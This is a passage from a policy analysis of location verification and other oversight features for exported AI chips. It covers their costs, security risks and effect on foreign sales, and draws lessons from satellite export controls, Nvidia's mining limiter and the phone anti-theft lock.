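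Chip makers' claim that they cannot verify a chip's location does hold in some narrower cases. An air-gapped data centre cannot answer a ping, so somebody has to visit it or vouch for it. Spoofing is also a problem. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access might extract a chip's private key. They propose recognising each chip by measurable traits of its hardware instead, and their method re-identified up to 100% of chips in small tests. Even without fingerprinting, a smuggler with 10,000 chips would have to extract 10,000 keys and keep machines running in the permitted country to use them, which is much more work than forging a delivery note.

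Supporters exaggerate as well. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a rebuttal of the industry's arguments, puts the accuracy of ping-based location verification at about 50 miles (80 km). At 100 km per millisecond, the round trip could take no more than 0.8 milliseconds, which would require a nearby server and almost no network delay. Tim Fist, a former engineer at the Institute for Progress, told Reuters to expect country-level accuracy. He thinks that would be useful because BIS currently has no idea which exported chips to investigate and could at least set aside those that have very likely not moved. His argument also answers much of the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's doubt about the chip in Singapore, because a ping can show that the chip is not in Shenzhen even though it cannot identify who controls it.

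Chip makers can still fairly say that they cannot yet build the more ambitious features. On-chip metering has no working prototype, and Reuters reports that stopping unlicensed chips from starting up would be technically harder than locating them.

### What location checks would cost

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimates that software-only location verification would cost less than $1 million. The estimate covers setting up a scheme based on reply times and maintaining it for several years.

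IAPS has also published figures for a larger network, which Transformer reports as 100 to 500 servers at roughly $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The $1 million estimate must be for a different scheme, because it would cover only ten such servers for four years and leave nothing for engineers. It is presumably for a small network, and IAPS does suggest that designers start with chips at particularly high risk of diversion. Rented cloud servers, like those in the H100 demonstration, might also be cheaper.

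The difference hardly matters to Nvidia, whose data-centre business took in $12.5 million about every 15 minutes in its latest quarter. Staff could cost more than servers, because someone has to follow up on each chip that stops responding. The New York Times counted only about three dozen of Nvidia's 42,000 employees on its trade compliance team.

The alternative to pings is to send inspectors. Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compared the two methods in a 2026 cost-benefit analysis. They found pings more cost-effective and concluded that the best system would probably combine them with a few inspections.

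This result is unsurprising because one more ping costs almost nothing once the servers are running, while every inspection needs another trip. If a visit cost $10,000 (an invented figure), checking 1,000 sites four times a year would cost $40 million, and a smuggler would still have three months between visits to move the chips. Inspection by video is cheaper, but Avellar and Grunewald warn that someone could stage the scene or generate the footage with AI. They suggest using pings to find anomalies and sending inspectors only to investigate those.

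The published estimates for hardened hardware cover how long it would take, but not what it would cost. CNAS estimates 18 months to four years, which is broadly in line with Transformer's estimate of two to three years for a major change to a chip's architecture.

The industry objects to the deadline in the Chip Security Act, which would give companies 180 days. IAPS estimates that a software scheme could take as little as six months, which would use up the whole period even if everything went well. Chip designers are right if they say they cannot meet the deadline with new hardware, and they may be right about software too.

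### Which features would be unsafe

The safety objection gives different answers for different features. The table applies the test of an attacker who has taken full control of one.

| Feature | What the attacker could do |
|---|---|
| Signed reply to a ping | Learn roughly where a chip is, or fake its location |
| Usage meter | Learn how much work a chip does, or falsify the total |
| Adjustable bandwidth limit | Slow the links between chips and break up large training runs |
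| Offline licensing | Stop or slow chips by withholding their licences, or unlock smuggled ones |
| Remote off-switch | Stop many chips at once |

The signed reply to a ping contains no command that could stop the chip, and it reveals nothing about the owner's data or models. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund points out that Nvidia already sells attestation to customers who want proof that nobody has tampered with their machines, and a ping uses the same mechanism. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's worry about slower chips seems misplaced for pings, because signing an occasional short message takes almost none of a chip's time.

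The code that delivers a feature can be riskier than the feature itself. A monitoring program runs on the customer's server, and a bug in it might let an attacker into the rest of the machine. The Fleet Intelligence program is open source, so customers can check it for such bugs. Any added risk should also be compared with the risk that owners of AI chips already accept when they install firmware signed by Nvidia. A thief with Nvidia's signing key could do far more damage than one who had broken into a location server.

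The Center's point about sensitive sites is harder to dismiss. A database of where the world's AI chips are would interest foreign intelligence services, even if it gave only the country or region. Fleet Intelligence, a commercial product, gathers more than that, and a record of power use could reveal when a company is training a model. A check that reported only location would expose less. If the check is software, the designer can also leave it off chips that stay in the United States, which would not be possible with a circuit built into every chip.

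Nvidia's argument is much stronger against off-switches and offline licensing. A hospital scanner that depends on a remote licence server could stop working if its licence isn't renewed, and an attacker could block renewals without access to the hospital's systems. Designers could reduce the risk by using long licences or restricting the feature to data-centre chips, but some would remain. A government that wants one of these features should expect to show why the benefit justifies the remaining risk.

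Chip makers' fear that location checks will lead to stricter requirements is a prediction about politics, so it can't be tested with evidence about the security of pings. The fear has some basis, because Foster says he will introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require each advanced chip to verify its licence before connecting. A legislature that wants location checks could address this fear by ruling out off-switches in the same law.

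### The objection about sales

Even if a feature is feasible and safe, a chip maker may still lose customers over it. Transformer suggests that this loss was Nvidia's underlying concern all along, because foreign buyers who distrust American chips may not care whether the feature is a tracker or a backdoor. Trade groups openly warn that mandatory tracking would cede more of the world market to Chinese competitors, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*.

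Nvidia has been frank about its commercial limits in private negotiations. In January 2026, officials were drafting terms for exports of its H200 chip to China, and one term would have required sellers to know who their cloud customers were before shipping. Nvidia's Teter called that requirement a deal-killer, according to Semafor.

A company's forecast of lost sales is weak evidence, since the company gains if officials believe it. Customers' behaviour is better evidence, and Nvidia has begun to produce some with Fleet Intelligence. If cloud companies abroad refuse Fleet Intelligence and buy from another chip maker, the objection that oversight features lose sales will have real support.

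### What moved Nvidia in November 2026

Nvidia had been making Fleet Intelligence compulsory in steps. On 6 November 2026 Bloomberg reported that cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners, which brings preferred access to its chips. Everyone else could still decline, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it was extending the requirement beyond Southeast Asia and would also check customers' sites after delivery.

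By then, Nvidia faced other pressures besides the new BIS rule and the tracking bill in Congress. Prosecutors in the United States and Taiwan had charged people over smuggled Nvidia hardware, and the Justice Department was investigating Megaspeed, a customer in Singapore that denies wrongdoing. The Democrats had just won both chambers of Congress. Huang had resigned on 12 November after reports about his relationship with a Megaspeed executive and returned later that month. The Korea Times' *Nvidia adds AI chip tracking, security chiefs ahead of Huang's hearings* (2026) presents Nvidia's measures as a response to lawmakers' scrutiny.

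A technical breakthrough cannot have prompted the policy, because Nvidia had been able to estimate which country a chip was in since at least December 2025. The controversy over Huang cannot explain the policy's start either, because the requirement in Southeast Asia became public six days before he resigned. But the controversy may well explain why Nvidia announced the wider version on the eve of the hearings.

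The BIS rule is harder to dismiss as a cause. It took effect after the Southeast Asian requirement, but Nvidia had expected it. The company said in July that the proposal could have "a material impact on our business", according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. The same article suggests that the tracking requirement could ease some of lawmakers' concerns, which would give Nvidia a reason to act before Congress did. On this evidence, the threat of new rules and the criminal cases probably explain the policy, and the hearings probably explain its date. But nobody outside the company can say how much each contributed.

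The case shows that a dominant designer can impose location checks on some of its customers without new silicon and before any law requires them. It also makes it difficult for Nvidia to keep arguing that compulsory location software is a backdoor. It is unclear whether the checks will catch anyone. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance* quotes TechCrunch's judgement that the tool "cannot unilaterally identify smuggled inventory". Nvidia has given no timetable, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* found no stated penalty for a cloud company that fails to comply.

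AMD would make a useful comparison because it sells AI chips under the same BIS rule and would be subject to the same bills, but its chief executive is not at the centre of a scandal. If AMD introduces a similar requirement in the next year, the threat of regulation is the more likely cause. If it does nothing, and Nvidia's requirement lapses once Congress loses interest, the hearings probably mattered more than the threat of regulation.

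## Estimating how many foreign customers a feature would cost

In the worked example, an oversight feature stops paying for the invented designer once it drives away about 3.2% of foreign sales. A designer or an official can't look up in advance what share a real feature would drive away, but can estimate it by dividing foreign buyers into three groups.

Export rules bar some foreign buyers or soon will, so the designer loses those sales with or without the feature. Other buyers could get a comparable chip elsewhere, and some of them will. The rest have no real alternative, so nearly all of them will keep buying even if they dislike the feature. The expected loss is the sum of each group's sales multiplied by the share that leaves because of the feature. The table shows this calculation with invented figures.

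| Foreign buyers | Sales | Share that leaves because of the feature | Sales lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barred anyway | $2bn | 0% | $0 |
| Have a rival supplier | $15bn | 10% | $1.50bn |
| Have no rival supplier | $43bn | 0.5% | $0.22bn |
| Total | $60bn | 2.9% | $1.72bn |

On these numbers, the feature barely pays for itself. If twice as many buyers had a rival supplier and left at the same rates, the designer would lose 5.2% of its foreign sales and the feature would lose money. So most of the work in making the estimate is deciding which buyers have a real alternative and how readily they would switch.

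### China's reaction to suspected tracking

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over "backdoor safety risks" in its H20 chip. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025) reported that the regulator cited unnamed American experts, who supposedly said that Nvidia had mature technology for tracking chips and disabling them remotely. According to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), the regulator also pointed to US lawmakers' calls for "tracking and positioning" functions in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

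China was reacting to a proposal, since at that point Congress had passed no tracking law and Nvidia had announced no tracking feature. Days later, White House official Michael Kratsios confirmed that the government was discussing software or physical changes to chips for better location-tracking, Taipei Times reported.

China's internet regulator then told big technology firms to stop ordering H20s until it had finished a security review, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Engadget's *China reportedly discouraged purchase of NVIDIA AI chips*. The state planning agency asked companies not to buy any Nvidia chips. Nvidia had promised Chinese customers about 700,000 H20s, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban*.

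NVIDIA's total H20 sales fell from $4.6 billion in the quarter to April 2025 to about $50 million in the quarter to October. In the April quarter, the US licence requirement stopped NVIDIA from shipping another $2.5 billion worth. Fortune (2025) reported that the company sold none to China in the next quarter, although US licences had begun to arrive in July. On NVIDIA's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), finance chief Colette Kress said large orders "never materialized" and blamed geopolitics and stronger competition in China.

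The H200 did somewhat better. In January 2026 the US government began considering H200 licences case by case, and Beijing approved a first batch of more than 400,000 for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, according to TRT World's *China approves first Nvidia H200 chip imports as Beijing recalibrates AI policy* (2026). But few reached the mainland. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reported that by November about 600,000 were in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports. Nvidia still made its $2.4 billion from licensed chips of this generation in the quarter to October 2026. It has since stopped shipping them, and Kress gave no reason, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*.

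Nvidia's annual accounts show a gentler decline, because they cover all its products and count customers by where they are headquartered, regardless of where they use the chips. The *Segment Information* in those accounts lists revenue from China and Hong Kong of $12.3 billion, $25.0 billion and $19.7 billion in the three years to January 2026. Over those three years, it fell from 20% to 9% of Nvidia's total revenue.

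### How much of the loss came from the suspected feature

Without the US licence rule, Nvidia would have sold about $7.1 billion of H20s in the quarter to April 2025. Two quarters later it sold almost none. The difference, about $7 billion a quarter, equals 12% of Nvidia's total revenue at the time. The tracking allegations cost Nvidia at most roughly this much, and probably far less, because several other things were also depressing sales.

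The first was the US government's rule, which had stopped H20 shipments more than three months before the summons. Buyers who expected a ban may also have placed some of the early orders to stockpile chips. In July, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said on television that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack". The Financial Times reported that Chinese officials found his remarks insulting and pushed domestic chips harder as a result.

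Industrial policy probably mattered most. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, Tang and Tran (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, describe reports that Beijing made some import approvals depend on buying domestic chips in a "70:30" ratio. They see this as part of a long-standing effort to limit reliance on American technology. Beijing's treatment of the H200 also fits industrial policy better than a fear of tracking. According to TechRepublic's *ByteDance, Tencent Receive 20,000 Nvidia H200 Shipments Under Relaxed Beijing Rules*, Beijing told companies to keep most of their H200s in Hong Kong, where engineers on the mainland can use them remotely. If Washington could track or disable a chip in Shenzhen, it could do the same in Hong Kong, so the move does little for security, but it does keep the mainland market open for Huawei.

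Chinese companies seem much less worried than their government. The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* reported in October 2026 that the three firms had ordered more than 3 million RTX PRO 5500 cards, a weaker Nvidia product still allowed under US rules. The $35 billion overstates real demand, because Nvidia told partners to expect as little as 5% to 10% of their orders, and buyers who expect rationing often order more than they need. Even so, the companies would be unlikely to place such orders if they thought Nvidia's chips were being used to spy on them.

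Chinese buyers are therefore barred from buying the most advanced chips with or without the feature. The RTX cards are the main exception. But the Chip Security Act would apply to chips in particular export-control categories, so a card designed to stay outside them would not need the feature.

The reaction could still spread. CSIS, a Washington think tank, warns in *The Architecture of AI Leadership* that Beijing will present even limited tracking as American overreach and encourage non-aligned countries to doubt US suppliers. CSIS compares this to the F-35 fighter jet, which Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying, partly because its software gives the US control over it. Rising costs and a wish for independence also influenced them, and CSIS does not estimate how many sales the jet lost because of its software. Two other cases have better figures.

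### Satellites after 1999

In March 1999 the US government, on orders from Congress, moved commercial communications satellites to the Munitions List, the State Department's list of controlled arms. Congress feared that two American makers, Loral and Hughes, had given China rocket know-how while investigating failed launches. The rule also covered components, so a European satellite with a single listed American part needed a US export licence. The French firm Alcatel Space, now part of Thales Alenia Space, responded by marketing satellites free of such parts. A Chinese rocket launched one of them, Chinasat 6B, in 2007.

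The US share of world revenue from satellite manufacturing fell from about 63% to about 42% over the following decade. The Aerospace Industries Association, a trade group, estimated in *Competing for Space* (2012) that the controls cost US manufacturers $21 billion between 1999 and 2009, or roughly $2 billion a year. But space companies that the Commerce Department surveyed for the Air Force in 2007 attributed only $2.35 billion in lost foreign sales over four years to the controls, or about $0.6 billion a year.

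Neither number measures the effect of the rule alone. A crash in the telecoms industry after 2000 cut satellite orders, and European makers were catching up anyway, so attributing the whole fall in market share to the rule overstates its effect. The survey figure could be too high, because the companies had a reason to exaggerate, or too low, because they could not count customers who never asked them for a bid.

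In the defence act for 2013, Congress let the president undo the change, and most commercial satellites returned to Commerce Department control in November 2014, though exports to China stayed banned. By then Thales Alenia had given up its US-free satellite line, after it emerged that an American supplier had sold it controlled parts without the right licences.

A location check would probably drive away fewer foreign customers than the satellite rule did. Under the satellite rule, foreign customers had to wait for a US licence before each purchase and couldn't be sure of getting one. A location check happens after delivery, so it doesn't delay the purchase. Satellite buyers also had a good European alternative. A loss of a third of market share, as in satellites, is therefore closer to a worst case for buyers who have a rival supplier than a forecast for all foreign buyers.

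### American technology after the 2013 disclosures

Edward Snowden's leaks in June 2013 showed that US intelligence was collecting data through American technology companies. This case is closer to what chip makers fear, because the leaks gave foreign buyers reason to think that American products could be used to spy on them.

Cisco, the American network equipment maker, reported that orders in the quarter to October 2013 fell 18% in China, 25% in Brazil and 30% in Russia. Those economies were also slowing, and Cisco's management did not think the Snowden leaks had a material effect overall, although one executive said they were making Chinese customers rethink decisions. By late 2014 the Chinese central government's approved purchasing list included no Cisco products, down from 60 in 2012. As with the H20, Beijing also wanted to help domestic suppliers, and Huawei was ready to replace Cisco.

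US cloud companies fared much better than forecast. In August 2013, Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, predicted that they would lose $21.5 billion to $35 billion over three years, assuming they lost 10% to 20% of the foreign market. Some customers left; the German government, for example, ended a contract with the US telecoms company Verizon in 2014. Yet Synergy Research Group found that European providers' share of their own cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022, mostly because Amazon, Microsoft and Google grew faster. The American companies might have grown faster still without the leaks, so the true loss is unknown. But most European customers who distrusted US surveillance evidently bought American anyway, because no local provider offered anything as good.

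### Who could replace an American chip now

Huawei is the strongest non-American supplier. It shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier, according to research firm IDC's figures in The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*. Huawei had 28% of the Chinese market, against 34% for Nvidia, whose shipments fell by 44%. Alibaba's chip unit had 7%, and the other Chinese makers had 5% or less each. Chinese suppliers together have more than 50% of the Chinese market, but Nvidia still dominates the training of the most advanced models, according to the headline of Li (2026), *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*.

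These figures are chip counts. Huawei's chips are weaker, so its share of computing power is smaller than its share of chips. Tang and Tran judge that even the H200, which is at least two generations old, beats Huawei's Ascend chips on software, networking in large clusters and performance per watt, though the gap narrows when developers tune their systems closely to Chinese hardware. A cloud company in Thailand that gave up Nvidia's current chips for Huawei's would lose a lot of speed and have to adapt software its engineers wrote for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform.

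A foreign customer that wanted to switch to Huawei chips might not be able to buy them. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's chairmen, said in autumn 2026 that the company had no plans for large-scale exports because demand in China already exceeded what it could make, according to Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc*. Countries with an urgent need might get limited quantities.

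CSIS expects suppliers in Europe and Israel to benefit if buyers lose trust in US chips. None of these suppliers is among the major designers in Epoch AI's estimates, and CSIS says designing a leading-edge AI chip costs more than $500 million. For the next year or two, the realistic alternative to an Nvidia chip is another American chip, from AMD or Google, so a law that covered every US designer would leave customers who dislike location checks with very few alternatives.

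That estimate will become outdated as Huawei grows. Its shipments in China rose by nearly 90% in a year, and at that rate it could soon have chips to spare for export. Chips with a firmware feature that ships next year will compete with today's weak rivals, but if the feature needs four years of hardware development, the competition will be whatever Huawei is selling in 2030.

### Making the loss smaller

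Buyers have less to fear from a feature that reveals little. Tang and Tran report that existing demonstrations of location verification are accurate to within a few hundred miles. That can be too imprecise to show which side of a border a chip is on, but it also doesn't reveal the address of a military data centre. If a designer limits the feature to reporting only the country or region, foreign customers have one less reason to leave.

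Customers could also hold the records themselves. A data centre would store its chips' signed replies and the server's signed timings, and hand them over only when BIS audits it. The signatures would prevent it from altering the records, and BIS could treat missing records as a failed check. Nvidia partly does this, since it does not automatically receive location data from every customer that uses Fleet Intelligence, according to Tom's Hardware. Open designs also help, because they let suspicious buyers check that a feature contains no hidden off-switch.

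The satellite case suggests getting allied countries to apply the same rule to their own suppliers. Otherwise a European start-up could advertise untracked chips, just as Alcatel advertised satellites without American parts. Such an agreement should be easier to reach now, while those countries have few AI chip makers to protect. A US law could also include a waiver for cases where the rule puts American firms at a disadvantage.

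None of this would satisfy a government that wants to be independent of American technology. Tang and Tran warn that each additional layer of monitoring, even if narrow, gives countries another reason to build their own computing capacity.

Comparing orders from neoclouds inside and outside the United States over the next year would show whether foreign buyers are leaving, because Nvidia's new requirement applies only to those outside. The comparison should exclude the five countries newly subject to licensing, because the BIS rule alone could reduce orders there.

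The estimate should also count cancelled orders and purchases from rivals, because Nvidia's revenue may not change during the shortage. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the same BIS rule would cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, but Kress said the backlog of orders would absorb the whole effect, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

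## Choosing features that makers or buyers already want

An oversight feature may drive some customers away, but it may also include something that other customers want. One test is whether anyone would pay for the feature if no regulator existed. A buyer might pay more for a chip that has it, or the designer might fund it to protect its own revenue.

Even a little private demand for a feature helps. The hypothetical chip designer in the worked example would break even if a feature drove away about 3.2% of its $60 billion in foreign sales. If the feature also let it charge those customers 0.5% more, it would earn an extra $300 million a year, and the break-even loss would rise to about 3.9% of foreign sales. It would earn that money whether or not the government was planning new export limits, so its decision to adopt the feature would depend less on predicting policy.

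### Ranking the features

Honest buyers gain little from oversight itself, but they do want some of the functions that designers would use to build it. The chip maker Infineon puts a cryptographic key in each chip at the factory, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, so customers can check that the chip is genuine and that nobody has tampered with it on the way. In 2020 Infineon also studied location tracking, which would have meant programming and testing chips in isolated secure rooms. That would have turned a $2 microcontroller into a $5 one, so Infineon relied on the key instead. (An extra $3 would hardly matter on an AI chip that sells for about $30,000.)

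Some buyers have their own reasons to want location checks too. Some customers have to keep their data in a particular country, and companies already use pings to check where a server is. An owner might also want to trace stolen chips.

The table ranks the features by private value. The ratings are rough judgements, because most of these features have no market price.

| Feature | Who might want it without a regulator | Private value | Oversight value |
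|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Buyers who want proof that a chip is genuine and runs the right software | High | High, because most other features depend on it |
| Fleet inventory | Operators who need to find idle or faulty chips | High | Medium, because a dishonest owner can leave chips out |
| Confidential computing | Customers with secret data or models on rented chips | High | Low alone, but it supplies parts for other features |
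| Ping-based location verification | Customers with data that must stay in one country; owners worried about theft | Medium | High against diversion |
| Usage metering | Few, because cloud companies can bill from their own records | Low | High for checking the size of training runs |
| Bandwidth limits | The designer, to keep cheap chips out of large clusters; hardly any buyers | Low | High against large unauthorised training runs |
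| Offline licensing | The designer, to charge for use; hardly any buyers | Low, and negative for many buyers | Very high, because it can stop a chip |

Private buyers pay for information they control, but rarely for limits that someone else controls. Most features that give a regulator real power over a chip therefore rank low in private demand. Attestation and location verification are the best features to start with, because they have private buyers and also help against diversion.

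Buyers who want a feature may reject it if it also restricts the chip. Geofencing, for example, uses a location check to slow or stop the chip outside an approved area. A bank that would welcome proof of where its data is might well refuse a chip that someone else can switch off.

### Confidential computing

Companies usually encrypt data when they store it or send it over a network, but a processor has to decrypt the data to work on it. Whoever runs the machine may then be able to read it. Confidential computing prevents this by doing the work in a protected part of the processor that the machine's operator cannot read. Before sending the key that unlocks the data, the customer asks for an attestation and checks that the chip is genuine and runs the expected software.

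AI developers have a strong reason to want chips that protect a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training). They rent many of their chips, and a thief who copied the weights would have the model. CNAS reports that leading developers have asked for higher standards of physical security and confidential computing.

Buyers' demand for these features could pay for much of what oversight needs. A location check can use the same private key, and a usage meter could keep its count in the same protected area. O'Gara and colleagues note that encrypted links between chips, which a bandwidth limit would need, could also protect weights during training. A developer worried about theft might therefore pay for the encrypted links, although it would never pay for the bandwidth limit.

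Confidential computing features can't be reused for oversight where the two face different attackers. Confidential computing protects a customer from the cloud company, its staff and other intruders. Cloud staff have physical access to the machines, but a company that took chips apart to steal from its customers would risk its whole business. Oversight features also have to withstand a smuggler, who owns the chip, can spend months on it and can accept destroying a few.

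The gap is smaller for model weights, because a foreign government might try to steal those too. CNAS therefore expects research on protecting AI developers to strengthen oversight features as well. But a customer who uses confidential computing wants it to work, so they can safely be given an off switch. A smuggler would use the same switch to disable an oversight feature. Somebody other than the customer will probably have to pay for protection against the chip's own owner.

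Confidential computing can also make oversight harder, because a cloud company that cannot read its customers' data may not know what they are training. An outsider would learn only the facts that the chip can sign. Designers would have to decide early which facts to include, such as the total amount of computing, and persuade customers to accept disclosing them.

### Restrictions that chip makers chose for profit

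Chip makers have sometimes restricted their own hardware without pressure from a regulator. In February 2021, when cryptocurrency miners were buying up gaming cards, Nvidia announced that its new RTX 3060 would detect Ethereum mining and run it at about half speed. Ethereum was then the main currency mined on such cards. In *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, Nvidia presented the restriction as a way to keep cards available for gamers. It launched a separate line of mining cards, CMP, at the same time.

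The mining cards had no display outputs, which Nvidia said improved airflow. The lack of outputs also prevented miners from reselling the cards to gamers if mining became unprofitable, so the cards would never compete with Nvidia's new gaming products.

NVIDIA's mining cards brought in $550 million in the year to January 2022, according to its *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2022 Results*. That was 2% of the company's revenue, and sales had fallen to $24 million in the last quarter. The cards were a poor deal unless they were cheap, because the top model did about 40% less mining per watt than the RTX 3080 gaming card, according to figures in AnandTech's *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware*.

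Gaming revenue rose 61% to $12.5 billion in the same year, but the limiter explains little of that increase. Gaming cards were already scarce, so Nvidia could sell gamers any cards that miners turned down. The limiter therefore cost Nvidia little and may have earned it some goodwill. The limiter could slow mining but didn't identify miners, and Nvidia said it had limited visibility into how much mining affected demand, even though nearly all its new desktop gaming cards had the limiter by then.

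The limiter did not slow miners for long. Notebookcheck reports that Nvidia first disabled it by accident in one of its driver releases, and that mining software later bypassed it on most cards. Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022, and Nvidia removed the limiter about a month later. In a test for PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022), the new driver raised a card's mining speed from 75 million to more than 103 million calculations per second. Nvidia kept the restriction only as long as it had a commercial reason to, and a government that relies on such a restriction should expect to lose it when the commercial reason ends.

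Intel On Demand, which charged owners of some server processors to unlock functions already built into them, seems to have failed outright. Owners could make a one-time payment or buy a licence based on use. Customers objected that they had already bought the circuits, and TechRadar's *Widely panned is an understatement* says cloud companies refused to pay. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* says the scheme probably never took off, and no revenue figure has emerged to suggest otherwise. Intel archived the scheme's code in November 2025, and HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* says the newer Xeon 6 processors lack the pay-to-unlock function.

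On Demand was the closest commercial product to offline licensing, but much milder, because the processor still worked without a licence. If buyers rejected that, very few will choose a chip that stops working when its licence runs out. According to TechSpot, the functions on sale included Software Guard Extensions, Intel's technology for confidential computing. So even a security function that customers value may sell badly as a separate charge, and a designer would probably do better to include it in the price of the chip.

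### The phone anti-theft lock

The anti-theft lock on smartphones was more successful. It makes a stolen phone useless without the owner's password, and it went from a disputed proposal to a standard feature in about two years.

By 2013 almost one in three robberies in the United States involved a phone. Two prosecutors, George Gascón in San Francisco and Eric Schneiderman in New York, called phone makers to a meeting that June and urged them to add a "kill switch". That same week, Apple said it would include one, called Activation Lock, in iOS 7, which it released in September. The lock asks for the owner's Apple ID and password before anyone can reactivate the phone, even if a thief has erased it.

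Samsung proposed something similar, installing LoJack anti-theft software on its phones as standard, but the five biggest US mobile carriers turned it down, according to Collins (2013), in *Carriers reject kill switch for stolen smartphones*. One email that prosecutors reviewed described phones that were ready to ship with the software when the carriers ordered Samsung to remove it.

The carriers' trade group, the CTIA, argued that hackers could use a kill switch to disable phones, including those of the Defense Department. Nvidia made much the same argument about AI chips 12 years later. Gascón alleged that the carriers had another motive, which was to keep collecting billions of dollars in theft insurance premiums.

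The allegation is plausible but unproven, because the emails that Collins describes show that the carriers refused but not why. The effect on their insurance income was also uncertain, since fewer thefts would reduce both claims and demand for cover. Ojas Rege, a security expert, told Collins he did not believe profit was behind the resistance, but he was talking about the priorities of phone makers, who did not collect the carriers' premiums.

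In California, State Senator Mark Leno introduced a bill to make the lock compulsory. In April 2014, the CTIA announced that the biggest phone makers and carriers would offer an optional lock from July 2015. But it still opposed Leno's bill, which required phones to have the lock on by default, according to Consumer Federation of California's *Lawmakers reject bill requiring cell phone kill-switch*. The bill failed that month by two votes, although Leno had agreed to delay its start by six months to July 2015, according to Computerworld's *California phone kill-switch bill fails vote in state senate*. Thompson (2014) reported in *California smartphone 'kill switch' bill advances* that further amendments then won over Apple and Microsoft. By May the bill no longer covered tablets, and the Senate passed it 26 to 8. It became law in August.

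The law lets the owner turn the lock off and exempts models from before 2015 that the maker cannot reasonably adapt (Justia, *2017 California Code*, 2017). It applies only to phones sold in California, but a separate handset for one state would have been expensive, as Computerworld had predicted, and the major makers adopted the requirements nationwide.

### Did the lock reduce thefts?

From January 2013 to December 2014, iPhone thefts fell by 25% in New York and 40% in San Francisco, according to officials' figures in SC Magazine's *Smartphone thefts decline following introduction of kill switch*. Robberies of all phones fell less, by 16% in New York and 27% in San Francisco. If the two sets of figures are comparable, thefts of phones without Apple's lock fell less than thefts of iPhones, which suggests that the lock helped, though the officials who published the figures had campaigned for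 it.

National figures are harder to interpret. Consumer Reports estimated that thefts in the United States fell from 3.1 million in 2013 to 2.1 million in 2014. But its estimate for 2012 was only 1.6 million, eWeek reports, so the 2013 figure may reflect an unusually bad year or an overestimate.

The Home Office's *Reducing Mobile Phone Theft and Improving Security* (2014) has the most careful measurement, comparing iPhone thefts in London before and after iOS 7. By early January 2014, thieves were taking 3 to 15 fewer iPhones a day than the earlier trend implied. London had almost 100,000 phone thefts in 2013, and more than half of the stolen phones were iPhones, or roughly 140 a day, so the drop was about 2% to 11%. This was less than four months after the launch, when owners still had to turn the lock on themselves. The lock is meant to deter theft by lowering the resale value of stolen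 phones, and police intelligence also indicated that stolen iPhones were selling for less on the black market.

Other things were changing at the same time. London's police began extra patrols in theft hotspots in February 2013, and Apple launched iOS 7 alongside new iPhones, which usually bring a temporary rise in thefts. Across England and Wales, the share of phone owners who had a phone stolen fell from 1.7% to 1.2% between the 2013/14 and 2014/15 surveys. In *Reducing Mobile Phone Theft and Improving Security* (2016), the Behavioural Insights Team thought it likely that better security played a significant part in the fall but could not be certain. In its London figures, however, the iPhone's share of stolen phones rose slightly, from 56% to 58.8%, after Apple introduced the lock. More Londoners may have owned iPhones by then, but the team had no market-share data to check this.

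The lock probably reduced thefts, although by less than its supporters said. The California law can't have directly caused the early falls in theft, because it did not take effect until July 2015. Apple had turned the lock on by default in September 2014, shortly after the law passed but ten months before the law required it.

### What carries over to AI chips

The lock spread partly because Apple could add it without anyone's permission. Apple controlled the iPhone's software, while Samsung gave in to the carriers even though it sold more than twice as many smartphones worldwide. Nvidia's position is closer to Apple's, because Nvidia signs the firmware on its chips and no distributor can remove a function from that firmware. But a few cloud companies buy a large share of its chips, and they could pressure Nvidia as the carriers pressured Samsung. A smaller designer such as AMD would find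 it even harder to resist them.

The threat of legislation helped in both cases. Apple made its announcement the same week that prosecutors met the phone makers, and Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence mandatory for some customers while Congress was considering a tracking law.

The cost of making separate versions would give makers less reason to include an oversight feature in every AI chip, since a designer can leave the firmware for it off chips sold domestically. Leaving out new circuits is harder because a second chip design is expensive, but a large enough market can justify the expense, as it did when Nvidia designed the H20 for China.

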